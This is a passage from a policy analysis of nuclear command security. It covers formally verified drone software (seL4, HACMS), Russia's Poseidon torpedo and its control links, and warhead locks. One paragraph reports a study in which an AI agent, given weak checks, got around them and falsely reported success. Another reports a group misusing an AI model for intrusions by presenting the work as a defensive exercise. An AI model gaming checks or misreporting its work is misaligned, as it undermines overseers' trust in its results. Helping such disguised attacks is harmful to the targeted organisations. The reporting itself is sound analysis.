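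The last two resemble the always/never requirement on a smaller scale. The vehicle never acts on a forged command and always acts on a genuine one, provided that the command arrives. A jammer can still stop it from arriving, whatever has been proved about the software.

#### Keeping the camera away from the controls

The researchers could not verify every line of code on a helicopter, so they looked for the parts that mattered most. The most important was the kernel, the core of the operating system. It controls every other program's access to memory and hardware, so anyone who controls it controls the computer.

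They used a very small kernel called seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code. Its developers spent two person-years designing and writing it and eleven more proving it correct, in a proof of about 480,000 lines. Under seL4, a program can affect another only if it holds a specific permission to do so. The developers proved that no program, whatever code it runs, can gain more permissions than the designers' policy allows or alter data that the policy puts off limits. An intruder who takes over one program therefore can't use it to alter others beyond what the policy permits.

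Little Bird had a flight computer, which kept it in the air, and a mission computer, which handled communications, the camera and the planned route. The mission software was originally one large application, so a flaw anywhere in it exposed everything. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, describes how Boeing's engineers changed this in stages:

1. They put the whole application inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, running on seL4. This step added no security but made the next one possible.
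2. They split it into separate virtual machines for different jobs, with only narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote the critical parts, such as encryption and the ground link, as small separate programs in a language that prevents memory errors. The camera software stayed in its own virtual machine, unverified and presumably full of holes.

Commands from the ground could then reach the flight computer only through a component that checked their authenticity. The developers compare the process to reinforcing an old building against earthquakes. This approach is encouraging for nuclear forces, which run much old software that they will not replace all at once.

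#### What the red team tried

In the first round, the red team again had the source code and design documents, and it had six weeks to disrupt the rebuilt quadcopter by radio, but it failed. In the second round, which included Little Bird, DARPA gave the team administrator access to the part of the mission computer that ran the camera software, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The team could run any code there and broke the camera application, but it could not get out of that partition or affect the flight, even when it attacked the quadcopter in the air.

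In the final demonstration, near Mesa, Arizona, in February 2017, Little Bird flew itself around some hills while its mission computer came under attack from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attacks represented the threats from a corrupt supplier and a disloyal technician, and the USB stick was similar to the hard drives at Creech. Some subsystems were compromised, but the helicopter flew safely. It also had a geofence, a verified program that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area.

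The seL4 developers say a safety pilot was aboard because aviation rules required one, but never touched the controls. DARPA mentions two test pilots and presents their presence as a sign of its confidence in the software. They were also a backup in case the software failed.

DARPA later let hackers at DEF CON, a large security conference, attack the quadcopter, and they also failed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. Failed attacks alone are limited evidence, because a richer opponent might spend years where the red team had weeks. But these failures are consistent with the proofs, and the red team had advantages that most intruders lack.

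### What the proofs leave out

DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) states that proving software does only what it should "implies someone cannot hack it". But Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme, caution that the results hold only if the assumptions behind them hold, and that the guarantees may be weaker than users need.

One example is CompCert, a verified compiler, or program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Researchers who tested compilers with many random programs found bugs in CompCert too, but these were in an unverified part and in the assumptions about the hardware. The verified part held up better than any other compiler they tested.

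HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct, so a hidden flaw in a chip could break the separation between programs even if the proof about the kernel was sound. The design also assumed that attackers could not obtain the encryption keys. The helicopter would obey commands from a thief with a real key, as its specification required. This makes the credential stealer at Creech more worrying than its effects in 2011 suggest.

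Sensors are another weak point. The geofence can stop malicious software from flying the helicopter out of its area only if it has the helicopter's correct position. If that position comes from satellite signals alone, the kind of deception used at White Sands could defeat the geofence. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) likewise describes a class of attack that threatens drones protected by the HACMS approach alone.

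Programs that share a processor under seL4 can leak information through the time their operations take, and proofs that seL4 prevents this were still in progress in 2026, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). In one abstract, Anjana Rajan of the company Atalanta warns that a system may remain unpredictable even if every component behaves as proven. On Little Bird, too, the case for the whole aircraft's security relied on an informal argument from the kernel's proofs.

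Even so, separation contains a corrupted program better than a crew can. A pilot must notice a problem before pulling a circuit breaker, whereas seL4 confines the program whether or not anyone has noticed. Separation does not help with a crew's other jobs. Verified software will still accept a plausible but false position and carry out an authentic order that nobody should have given.

### From Little Bird to the Reaper

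Formal verification has since moved closer to operational aircraft. Collins Aerospace, one of the main HACMS contractors, led a follow-on programme called CASE, which aimed to build in resilience from the design stage. It now leads a team in the PROVERS programme, which is making the tools usable by ordinary engineers. Cofer's *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* describes how that team is rebuilding the mission software of small drones that launch from other aircraft. In 2025, the company demonstrated drone autonomy software running in a virtual machine on seL4, with the rest of the aircraft simulated (Collins Aerospace, 2025).

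In June 2025 the Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper, one of the drones flown from Creech, for a project of about 24 months that applies DARPA's tools to existing code. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) notes that testing a typical software upgrade on an older weapon system can take 12 to 18 months, and the project is meant to shorten that time. In a smaller scheme, described in DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, red teams will attack systems before and after engineers apply the tools. The results should be more informative than Little Bird's because the scheme will also measure the effort involved.

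### AI that proves and AI that breaks in

Little software had proofs mainly because they took so much effort to write, and AI has sharply reduced that effort. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (October 2026) reported in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that they had used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel for teaching, in 102 days. Even if both researchers worked on it full time, that is less than seven person-months for 6,657 lines of code, compared with eleven person-years for the 10,000 lines of seL4. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, but people do not have to read it because a separate program checks it.

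The seL4 proofs rule out data leaks between programs, except through timing, but the xv6 proof does not rule them out. In another respect xv6 was harder to verify, because it was not designed for verification. Fisher and colleagues had advised against verifying existing code, since it is much easier to write a program and its proof together. The agents verified xv6 anyway and exposed 11 bugs. If this extends to larger programs, some of the old code in weapon systems could be verified without a complete rewrite.

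In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software, including encryption, at roughly a twentieth to a fortieth of the usual supervision cost. Other tests and human reviews of the specifications found some defects that the proof checker had missed. When the checks were weak, the agent tried to get around them and reported success. A person therefore still has to make sure that the specification is correct, which may be the hardest part for a nuclear system.

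Attackers have the same technology. In November 2025 an AI company disclosed that a state-linked group had used its model to carry out most of an intrusion into roughly thirty organisations, by presenting the operation to it as a defensive exercise. The Modern War Institute article recounts the case and adds that the cyber agencies of the United States and four close allies warned seven months later that such models would soon reshape cyber operations. This weakens Lindsay's argument that an attack on nuclear systems would take long preparation. Attackers would still need to reach the system and learn how it works, although DARPA says that states have already stolen source code for sensitive military platforms.

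Flaws are easier to find than to fix safely. Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 vulnerabilities in July 2026, a record, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). In November, a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The US government said there was no sign of an attack or of a link between the outages. The article adds that rushing to patch flaws found by AI can itself cause failures.

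This problem would be worse for a nuclear force. Installing a patch quickly risks breaking the force's own communications, which would defeat the "always" half of the requirement, but if the force tests the patch for a year, an attacker with a similar AI model may find the same flaw. For old software without proofs, AI probably favours attackers for now, though it should favour defenders once they have verified the critical parts.

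Separating software components makes delays in fixing flaws less dangerous. If the camera program is isolated, a flaw in it can remain until the next fully tested upgrade. Flaws in the component that checks orders must be fixed without waiting for that upgrade, but designers can keep this component small enough to verify before anyone relies on it.

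## Poseidon, a nuclear weapon that travels for days without a crew

Poseidon is a Russian underwater vehicle, about 24 metres long, that carries a nuclear warhead and runs on a small nuclear reactor. A submarine would release it to cross an ocean by itself and explode at a port, a coastal city or a group of warships. Russia has not yet put it into service. Almost no radio signal can reach Poseidon where it travels. An aerial drone that loses its link can circle or fly back to base, but Poseidon has no base to return to.

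### What outsiders know

A Russian television broadcast revealed the project in November 2015, supposedly by accident. In *Poseidon*, a brief for the Hertie School in Berlin, Lemmer (2022) thinks the leak looked orchestrated. Some analysts took the weapon for propaganda, but the naval analyst H I Sutton disagrees with them in Covert Shores' *Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear Autonomous Torpedo demystified*. He points out that Russia built a test submarine, the Sarov, with a forward-facing hangar about 24 metres long when it could afford few submarines of any kind. According to Lemmer, US intelligence has reported at least 11 trials.

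On 29 October 2025 President Vladimir Putin announced another test, in which he said a submarine had launched the weapon and the weapon's reactor had then run "for a certain period of time", both for the first time. Janes describes only a successful separation from the carrier submarine. Three days after the announcement, Russia launched the Khabarovsk, the first submarine designed from the start to carry Poseidon. It reportedly holds six.

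Nilsen (2026) reports in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* that the Khabarovsk went to sea on 17 August 2026. He relied on Russian military blogs because neither the shipyard nor state media had announced the voyage. The submarine was due to enter service in 2020. It will join the Pacific Fleet, where Russia is still building a facility for Poseidon.

Official statements give no date for Poseidon's entry into service. On 26 July 2026 Putin said that it was in its final stages and moving towards combat duty (RIA Novosti, *Путин рассказал о постановке аппарата "Посейдон" на боевое дежурство*, 2026). Admiral Alexander Moiseev, the head of the navy, said that the fleet already had a carrier (Mamrov, *Главком ВМФ подтвердил наличие на флоте носителя беспилотников "Посейдон"*, 2026). He presumably meant the Belgorod, a converted cruise-missile submarine that joined the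 navy in 2022, but its presence in the fleet does not show that live weapons are aboard. US intelligence once estimated that Poseidon would enter service in 2027. Russian specialists now expect the first patrols by the end of the decade (Lenta.ru, *Российский ядерный «Посейдон» подежурит где-то в океане*, 2026).

Outsiders can check very little about the weapon's performance:

| Question | Visible evidence | Russian officials and media | Analysts |
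|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Test submarine, carriers, launch tubes in satellite images | Several tests, one with the reactor running | Real, with many details unknown |
| How fast is it? | None | Up to 200 km/h | About 70 knots (130 km/h) |
| How deep does it go? | None | 1,000 metres or more | Deeper than most crewed submarines |
| How large is the warhead? | None | 100 megatons at first, later 2 | Probably about 2 |
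| Can Russia recall it? | None | No clear official statement | Unknown |

### Two days to New York

Horowitz and colleagues estimate Poseidon's travel time to Lower New York Bay by dividing the distance by a speed of 70 knots, or 70 nautical miles per hour. That gives about 41 hours for the 2,900 miles from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and about 57 hours for the 4,000 miles from Bear Island, at the edge of the Barents Sea. The calculation requires distances in nautical miles, but theirs appear to be in ordinary miles. They also put Bermuda 750 miles from New York, which is about right in ordinary miles but nearly 90 too many in nautical miles. Since 70 knots is about 81 ordinary miles per hour, the two journeys would take about 36 and 50 hours.

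These trips could also take much longer. Lemmer notes that Poseidon may slow down to make less noise. At 25 knots, the speed he gives for an American attack submarine, the trip from the Denmark Strait would take four or five days.

The long journey could make a war harder to end. If two governments agreed on a ceasefire 12 hours after a launch from the Denmark Strait, the weapon would still be at least a day from New York. Horowitz and colleagues warn that if Russia could not recall it, the strike would continue while the two sides negotiated. Russia could tell the United States the route, but that might not be enough to stop the weapon. Sutton argues in Covert Shores' *Killing KANYON* (KANYON is NATO's name for Poseidon) that existing torpedoes would probably be too slow to chase it, so defenders would have to place sensors and weapons in its path.

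### Why seawater makes control difficult

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. A signal loses about 63% of its strength over every 250/√*f* metres, where *f* is its frequency in hertz. At 20,000 hertz, a frequency suitable for broadcasts to submarines near the surface, that distance is less than 2 metres. At 80 hertz it is about 28 metres, which would still leave less than a quadrillionth of the signal's strength at a depth of 1,000 metres. At that frequency, a message of a few characters takes many minutes to send. The transmitter also needs an antenna tens of kilometres long, so the weapon could not reply in the same way.

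Poseidon would have to come up or raise an antenna towards the surface to receive radio, and it would presumably have to slow down first. The Naval Submarine League describes a Pentagon concept for an underwater drone that would surface periodically to report its position and receive new instructions. A weapon that did this would lose some of the protection of depth and speed.

Sound travels much further underwater than radio. *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain* (Furgolle, 2026) describes a research vehicle, built decades ago by the University of Washington, that operators controlled by sound. But sound covers only about 1.5 kilometres a second in seawater, so a message takes about 45 minutes to travel 4,000 kilometres. Only low frequencies survive over such distances, and they carry little information. At 70 knots, Poseidon's own noise would probably drown out a faint signal. If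 the weapon replied by sound, an enemy with underwater microphones could hear it.

Optical and short-range radio links can carry more data, but they would need relay stations along the route. Furgolle names communications and endurance as the main limits on underwater drones, and Poseidon's reactor solves only the endurance problem.

### Three designs for the link

Russia has not disclosed whether Poseidon can receive messages after launch. That ability would affect how exposed the weapon is to intruders after launch, but it would be exposed before launch either way. One corrupted update could affect all six weapons on a submarine if they run the same software.

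| Design | What an intruder could reach after release | What leaders lose |
|---|---|---|
| No link | Only the sensors, by feeding them false data | Any way to stop the strike |
| Receive-only link for recall | The sensors and the recall command | Any confirmation that a recall arrived |
| Two-way link | The sensors and everything the link can command | Some of the weapon's concealment, each time it replies |

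Without a communications link, nobody can send the weapon a false order in transit. Sutton suggests that Poseidon may also navigate without satellites. That would protect it from the false satellite signals that fooled the drone at White Sands and let it keep working if Russia lost its satellites. On a two-day journey, it would still need an outside check on its position, such as comparing the seabed with a map.

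A receive-only link restores some control. A recall command would have to shut the weapon down or destroy it, which could leave a reactor and a warhead on the seabed. As with a bomber that accepts only a recall message, an intruder who forged the command could stop a genuine strike but not redirect it. A genuine recall might also fail to reach the weapon, which would then continue toward its target. Programming the weapon to stop unless it received a confirmation would avoid that, but ordinary reception problems underwater could then end a genuine attack even without jamming.

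A slow link leaves little room for a code that proves a message is genuine. This may matter less than it seems, because the owner can load single-use codes before departure and an intruder would have time for only a few guesses. The lack of an acknowledgement is a bigger problem, because a government that had sent a recall could not assure its enemy that the weapon had stopped.

With a two-way link, the weapon could confirm the recall and report faults. Leaders could also change its target, but so could an intruder who got past the authentication. Horowitz and colleagues warn that remote instructions would create new risks of malfunction and of interference by a third party that wanted to start a war. Designers could reduce the danger by letting the link stop the weapon but not redirect it.

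The receive-only design seems the best compromise for preventing an unwanted strike. It is less suited to Poseidon's apparent purpose, which is to retaliate even if the United States has destroyed most of Russia's missiles, satellites and leaders. A planner who expected that situation might see little use for a recall command and considerable danger that the enemy could forge one.

### Waiting on the seabed

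Lemmer mentions rumours of a version called Skif that would wait on the seabed until it received an order to launch. Russia would not need to keep a submarine nearby, where an enemy might track and sink it, but special ships would have to put the weapon in place and retrieve it. The Russian analyst Dmitry Boltenkov says in the October 2026 Lenta.ru article that Poseidon could lie motionless in the ocean and "come to life" when it receives a signal. He is not an official, and his remarks do not establish that Russia has such a weapon.

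The receive-only link is much more dangerous in this design because it carries the order to attack instead of the order to stop. A forged message could start a strike with no crew to question it, and blocking a real message could prevent a strike that had been ordered. If designers tried to solve the problem of blocking by treating a long silence as an order to attack, they would be adopting part of the logic of Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership had been destroyed. The weapon would also lie unguarded for long periods, and someone who found it could tamper with it or take it.

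The Seabed Treaty of 1972, to which Russia is a party, prohibits nuclear weapons on the seabed more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. A weapon that complied would have to stay close to Russia, where a cable could deliver the order. An outsider would find a signal sent by cable harder to imitate than one sent by radio or sound.

### How much it decides for itself

Lemmer asks whether Poseidon is a large torpedo that follows a programmed route or a drone that could roam the oceans for months, in touch with headquarters, until it was ordered to attack. Horowitz and colleagues cite a 2016 Russian article suggesting that Poseidon might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces. The Russian analyst Alexei Leonkov says it can follow an intricate route, according to Lenta.ru's *Атомная подлодка «Хабаровск»* (2026). He adds that cancelling its strike is impossible, although he may have meant that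 an enemy could not prevent it.

Sutton expects a simple, fairly direct route, because simple software is more reliable and the weapon's speed and depth can protect it. He argues that a true long-range drone would not need such high speed, and that Russia could release it from a pier instead of a launch tube in a huge submarine. The leaked drawing also appears to lack a buoyancy system, which a drone would need for slow manoeuvres.

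The disagreement depends partly on the target. A programmed route is enough to reach a city. Russia's defence ministry has also said that Poseidon can attack aircraft carrier groups, which could travel hundreds of miles while the weapon was on its way. To hit one, Poseidon would need either updated information from headquarters or the ability to find and follow ships by itself. Lemmer considers both difficult without risking detection, and some analysts doubt the anti-ship role for that reason.

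Sutton's view seems more likely to be right for strikes on the coast. Furgolle found that fully autonomous underwater drones were still at a very early stage in January 2026, which gives that view some indirect support, though his study leaves out torpedoes. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence in 2019 that Poseidon could choose its own targets.

Whether Poseidon follows a fixed route or reacts to approaching submarines also affects its security. A program that follows a fixed route is small enough to test thoroughly and perhaps to verify mathematically, and it uses few inputs that an enemy could falsify. Software that reacts to submarines depends on sonar, so an enemy could try to steer the weapon off course with false sounds. However, defenders may be able to predict a fixed route.

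### What the submarine's crew can prevent

The Khabarovsk and the Belgorod both have crews, so people have to release the weapon unless Russia deploys the seabed version. The crew can check that the order is authentic. If they doubt it or suspect a fault, they may be able to delay or refuse the launch, although Russia has not published its procedures. An intruder who sent a false order would have to deceive the crew as well as the submarine's computers.

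The submarine crew's physical control over Poseidon ends when the weapon leaves the submarine. A bomber crew can turn back hours into a flight, but the submarine crew must launch Poseidon a day or more before it explodes. If leaders learn an hour after launch that the warning of an attack was false, the crew cannot stop the weapon unless it has a communications link. The crew also may not be able to tell whether an intruder has altered the target data.

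Poseidon's role leaves more time for checks before release. Leonkov says that Russia would use it after its other strategic nuclear weapons. If so, spending an extra hour confirming the order would do little harm, whereas a missile force that expects to be hit within thirty minutes may not have an hour. But if an enemy is already hunting the submarine that carries Poseidon, the crew might have to release the weapons quickly or lose them.

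The seabed version would remove most of this safeguard. A crew would place the weapon before anyone ordered its use, perhaps months before, so it would have no order to check.

### Haeil and Burevestnik

North Korea has an underwater nuclear weapon called Haeil, or "tsunami". Marine Technology Magazine (2024) reports North Korea's claim that it is nuclear-powered, but this is doubtful. State media said in 2023 that one version had covered 1,000 kilometres in about 71 hours. That is less than 8 knots, which is possible on battery power. Because it is so slow, Haeil could spend as long underwater as Poseidon while travelling a much shorter distance, and it would have similar communication problems. North Korea says it can launch the weapon from a port or tow it out behind a ship, so the people who release it need not be aboard a submarine.

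Burevestnik is a Russian cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor, one of the weapons Putin presented alongside Poseidon in 2018. Russia's chief of the general staff said it flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours in an October 2025 test. It too could still be travelling long after leaders had changed their minds. Radio works in the air, so a recall link would be much easier to build than for Poseidon, but also easier for an intruder to reach. Ending the flight early would mean crashing a reactor, possibly in a country that had no part in the war.

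## Locks on the warhead itself

An intruder who took over an uncrewed bomber, or a torpedo like Poseidon, would still lack the code for a weapon locked with a permissive action link (PAL). The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s because it was worried about people with direct access to the weapons, such as allied pilots. A code held elsewhere can also stop hackers.

### How a safety switch became a lock

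PALs came out of work on preventing accidents. Crews kept the nuclear material of early American bombs in a separate capsule and often inserted it only on the way to the target. From 1957, new weapons had the material sealed inside. These weapons were ready to use at once, but they needed another safeguard against exploding in an accident. One such safeguard was the environmental sensing device, a switch that closes only under the conditions of real flight, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, promoted these devices for warheads bound for Europe, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a declassified history by a former Sandia safety engineer.

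A flight sensor was no use in a demolition charge, which soldiers carry into place. Don Wilkes of Sandia had invented a switch that could serve instead, because it closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. In 1960 his colleagues described the switch to Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at the Los Alamos laboratory.

That December, Agnew toured nuclear bases in Europe with a congressional committee. The committee came home critical of how the United States kept custody of weapons assigned to allied forces. According to an often repeated account, the visitors found a German or Turkish aircraft on a runway with live nuclear weapons aboard, an allied pilot in the cockpit and one young American sentry guarding it with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot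 the bomb instead.

Agnew realised that Wilkes's switch could keep a weapon locked until someone in authority supplied the code. Three high-level committees studied the idea in 1961 and 1962, and some of their studies favoured security measures that needed no new hardware. The armed services objected to the original name, "prescribed action link", and got the first word changed to "permissive". In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks for all American nuclear weapons with NATO roles. Stevens recalls that some officers resented equipment they thought civilians had forced on them. The batteries for the early locks became unreliable, which threatened the "always" half of the always/never requirement.

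Installing PALs took more than a decade. In 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the US defense secretary learned that many American tactical weapons had no PAL and that some of those countries' commanders wanted the weapons. The Pentagon took two more years to finish installing the locks.

### From three digits to twelve

The main types of PAL differed in how people entered the code and what else the lock could do:

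| Type | What it offered |
|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | A three-digit code, later four digits that two people could split between them |
| Category A | An electrically operated switch for missile warheads, which a crew unlocked on the ground with a portable device |
| Category B | Unlocking from an aircraft's cockpit and, in later models, a limit on wrong tries |
| Category D | Six-digit codes that could unlock different groups of weapons, run training exercises or disable a weapon |
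| Category F | Twelve-digit codes |

Newer types did not replace older ones quickly. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

Someone without the code can try to guess it or bypass the lock. The limit on tries deals with guessing. Designers considered bypassing harder to prevent, and in 1961 the Livermore laboratory began working on weapons that would disable themselves if anyone tampered with the lock. A weapon that has disabled itself must go back to the factory. How well this works is largely secret, so outsiders have to rely on the designers' confidence in it.

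Command disablement lets an authorised crew ruin a weapon before an enemy captures it. The older method was to blow up the weapons with charges fastened to the outside. Stevens watched troops rehearse this at bases in Europe and admired their efficiency, but he was astonished at the damage that destroying many weapons for real would cause. A 1960 Los Alamos study had found that, with some bomb designs, blowing up one weapon might detonate others nearby. A disablement code avoids much of this danger, but it adds another command that an intruder might forge, and a forged command would leave the owner with a weapon that did not work.

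Officials did not expect the locks to replace people. The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) calls PALs "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls" on the use of nuclear weapons.

### Accidents need a different design

In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two four-megaton bombs fell from it. The break-up resembled a real release closely enough to set off devices designed to respond to one. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through its normal arming sequence except that one switch was still set to "safe". Without that switch it might have exploded, according to Sandia reports published by the National Security Archive (2022).

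American nuclear weapons were involved in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion, according to *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998), a Sandia paper. Early engineers had nevertheless relied on some poor assumptions, such as that a fire would melt the soldered joints and break the circuit. A damaged circuit can behave unpredictably, so later designers built parts that would fail in a known way.

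Weapon designers put the parts needed for a nuclear explosion behind a barrier that keeps out electricity and other energy. A strong link is a rugged mechanical switch in that barrier that lets energy through only after receiving a long, specific pattern of signals. Most strong links lock up after a single error. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs to explode but that fails early in an accident. In a fuel fire, for example, a capacitor that stores energy for the detonators melts before the strong link fails.

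Weapons with this system typically have two strong links, one that responds to a deliberate human action and one that responds to the conditions of flight. The official requirement is that an accident must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear explosion. Analysis and tests support a failure chance of about one in a thousand for a single strong link. The chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, but only if they fail independently. Designers use a different mechanism for each link so that the same damage is less likely to defeat both. In 1998 the oldest American weapons still had no strong links of this kind.

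A strong link's pattern only has to be unlike anything a fire or short circuit could produce, so it doesn't need to be secret, and the government usually leaves it unclassified. A PAL code must be secret because the lock is meant to stop a person who is trying to open it. A weapon can therefore be very safe in a crash and still be easy for a thief to use, or the reverse.

Sandia keeps PALs and strong links, the weapon's safety switches, physically separate and assigns them to separate design teams. Stevens explains that a strong link should close as late as possible, after the attack is irrevocable, while a PAL should unlock soon after the order arrives so that the weapon is ready. These aims conflicted when the B61-5 bomb went on alert aboard old F-4 fighters, which could not send the strong link its pattern in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send the pattern on the ground when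 they entered the PAL code. The Air Force chose instead to bypass the strong link at loading, which left the bombs on alert with one of their two main safety features disabled.

The safety devices do little against a hijacker. If an intruder flies a bomber to a city and releases the weapon, the flight sensor will detect a real release. An intruder who controls the equipment that sends the strong link's pattern may also be able to send the pattern. Only the PAL requires something the aircraft does not have, so it has to stay locked while the aircraft is exposed to intruders.

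### Why guessing is the wrong worry

*Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) gives the chance of guessing a lock's code as the number of tries divided by the number of possible codes. For example, a hypothetical lock with a six-digit code has a million possible codes. If it shuts down after ten tries, ten different guesses have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. With a twelve-digit code, the chance would be 1 in 100 billion.

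Suppose an intruder can reach 100 of the six-digit locks. If every weapon has its own code, the chance of opening at least one is about one in 1,000, and a success will almost certainly open only one. If all the weapons share a code, the intruder can spread 1,000 different guesses over them. The chance of success is still one in 1,000, but success opens all 100. Separate codes limit the damage, but the owner must store and deliver more of them.

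Theft matters much more than guessing. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the chance of somebody stealing the code to a particular weapon while it is in service is 1 in 1,000. The chance of a lucky guess raises the total risk from 0.00100 to 0.00101. Changing to twelve digits removes nearly all the guessing risk but none of the theft risk, so it reduces the total by only about 1%.

Insiders may not need to steal a code if they know enough about the weapon. In 1961 Stevens noticed that the manuals and training courses for American crews described the weapons' circuits in extreme detail, and he recommended restricting them. The report containing his recommendation, by Sandia and the two laboratories that designed the nuclear parts, also called for a rule against anyone being alone with a nuclear weapon.

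A lock also gives no protection once it is open. When B-1 bombers stood nuclear alert, crews unlocked the PALs before takeoff, because the aircraft could not send the codes to the weapons in flight. A separate coded switch on the aircraft then prevented release until an order came. That was reasonable with a crew aboard, but on an uncrewed bomber, an intruder might control the machine that contains the remaining lock.

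The alternative is to send the code by radio during the flight. The weapon then stays locked until leaders decide to use it, but a jammer can block an attack they have ordered. An intruder in the aircraft's computers could also wait for the genuine code and then take the unlocked weapon to the wrong place. Encryption protects the code from eavesdroppers on the link, but not from an intruder in the computers that encrypt or decrypt it.

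Locks on launch equipment and locks on warheads are easy to confuse. According to a well-known story, the unlock code for American missile silos was once eight zeros. Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied PALs through declassified documents, objects in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that the story mixes up PALs, which lock the warhead itself, with other systems that control the use of weapons. The distinction matters because a lock on the launch equipment doesn't protect a warhead once someone has removed it from the missile.

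Locks on the missile can be useful as well as locks on the warhead. In the 1980s, the US Army planned computerised launch exercises for its Pershing II missile in which the countdown would stop one second before takeoff. Stevens formally dissented, fearing that somebody could turn an exercise into a real launch. The National Security Archive describes how an Army captain solved the problem with a device in the missile's first stage that needed a coded signal. A warhead lock alone would not have removed the danger, because a missile that lands without a nuclear explosion can still start a war.

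### Countries that relied on crews and keys

Britain did not fit PALs to the WE.177, a bomb that the Royal Air Force received from 1966. Britain had built 270 of them by 1977, according to *A History of the United Kingdom’s WE 177 Nuclear Weapons Programme* (Walker, 2019). Staff enabled the bomb with a simple key and used another tool to set how it would drop and explode. Nobody was allowed to be alone with it, and strict rules governed its transfer from storage to the loading supervisor and then to the aircrew. The bomb belonged entirely to Britain, so it did not raise the problem of foreign custody that had led the United States to develop its locks.

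Hackers cannot steal a metal key over a network, and jamming cannot stop someone from turning it. But the key does not ensure that anyone in government has approved the weapon's use. If nobody can reach the bomb in flight, someone has to turn the key before takeoff, and from then on the crew is the safeguard. The British system would therefore lose most of its protection on an uncrewed aircraft.

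In November 2007 the British defence ministry defended its arrangements for submarines after the BBC reported that a commander could, in theory, launch without a code from the prime minister's office. By contrast, according to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007), weapons in the United States, Russia and France would not arm without a code from the head of government.

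The United States has used both technical and human controls, and the Soviet Union may have done the same. Frankel wrote in 1990 that thousands of weapons on American naval vessels had no permissive action links (PALs) and depended on human procedures. The US Navy later added a different kind of control to its missile submarines, whose launch procedure also requires several members of the crew. One American account says that the Soviet Union relied on layers of people watching one another, but a former Soviet general implied that it also had technical controls.

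Procedures therefore seem to be an alternative to locks where loyal people stay close to the weapon and outsiders cannot easily reach it. They offer less protection when a weapon is abroad or travels without a crew.

### What a lock cannot contain

A working PAL that is still locked can prevent an unauthorised nuclear explosion even if the aircraft, the link and the operators' computers have all been compromised, though other kinds of harm remain possible. Torges would count this protection as integrity of command, and giving each weapon its own code adds containment.

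Locks do not solve the problem of theft, because a thief who cannot set off a weapon still has its nuclear material, and its owner still has a crisis. The material can also be lost. Part of one Goldsboro bomb, containing uranium, sank so deep into waterlogged farmland that searchers gave up after digging down 50 feet. The Air Force bought the right to stop anyone else from digging there. Locks also cannot alert anyone that weapons are missing, as they were in 2007, when the Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles between two bases and left them unguarded for hours.

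A lock also does not stop a crash from spreading radioactive material. In 1966, the conventional explosives in two bombs went off when the bombs hit the ground near Palomares, Spain. Two years later, a B-52 burned near Thule, Greenland, and the fire destroyed the four bombs aboard. Both accidents spread nuclear material widely, although neither caused a nuclear explosion. An intruder who crashed an uncrewed bomber carrying nuclear weapons could cause similar contamination without the code to unlock them.

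A false warning defeats a lock differently, by leading the legitimate owner to open it. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, warned that intruders in early-warning networks could corrupt the data a president would use to decide whether to launch, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers*. If the mistake were discovered while the missiles were in the air, a lock could no longer help.

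### Destroying a missile after launch

Frankel proposed that owners be able to destroy their nuclear missiles in flight with a coded command. Test missiles already had such a mechanism in case they strayed, but operational ones did not. He argued that a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union implied a duty to have one, because it requires the owner of a weapon in an accident to make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon".

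The command would go through satellites, and Frankel calculated that a 12-watt transmitter would be enough. Disarming the warhead would be cheapest, but the country in the missile's path might not believe it had worked. Frankel therefore wanted the missile to destroy itself in space where the other side could see it, perhaps with a very small nuclear explosion. A cruise missile could instead fly to an empty area and climb until radar could detect it.

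Former senator Sam Nunn made a similar proposal in 2001 and considered it a cheaper and more effective protection against accidental launches than missile defence (Cole, 2001). Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, want the United States to include the mechanism in Sentinel, its next land-based missile. They also recount the main objection: Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command, feared that hostile agents could use such a mechanism to disable American weapons, and the command worried that all its missiles might be destroyed in flight by the Soviet Union.

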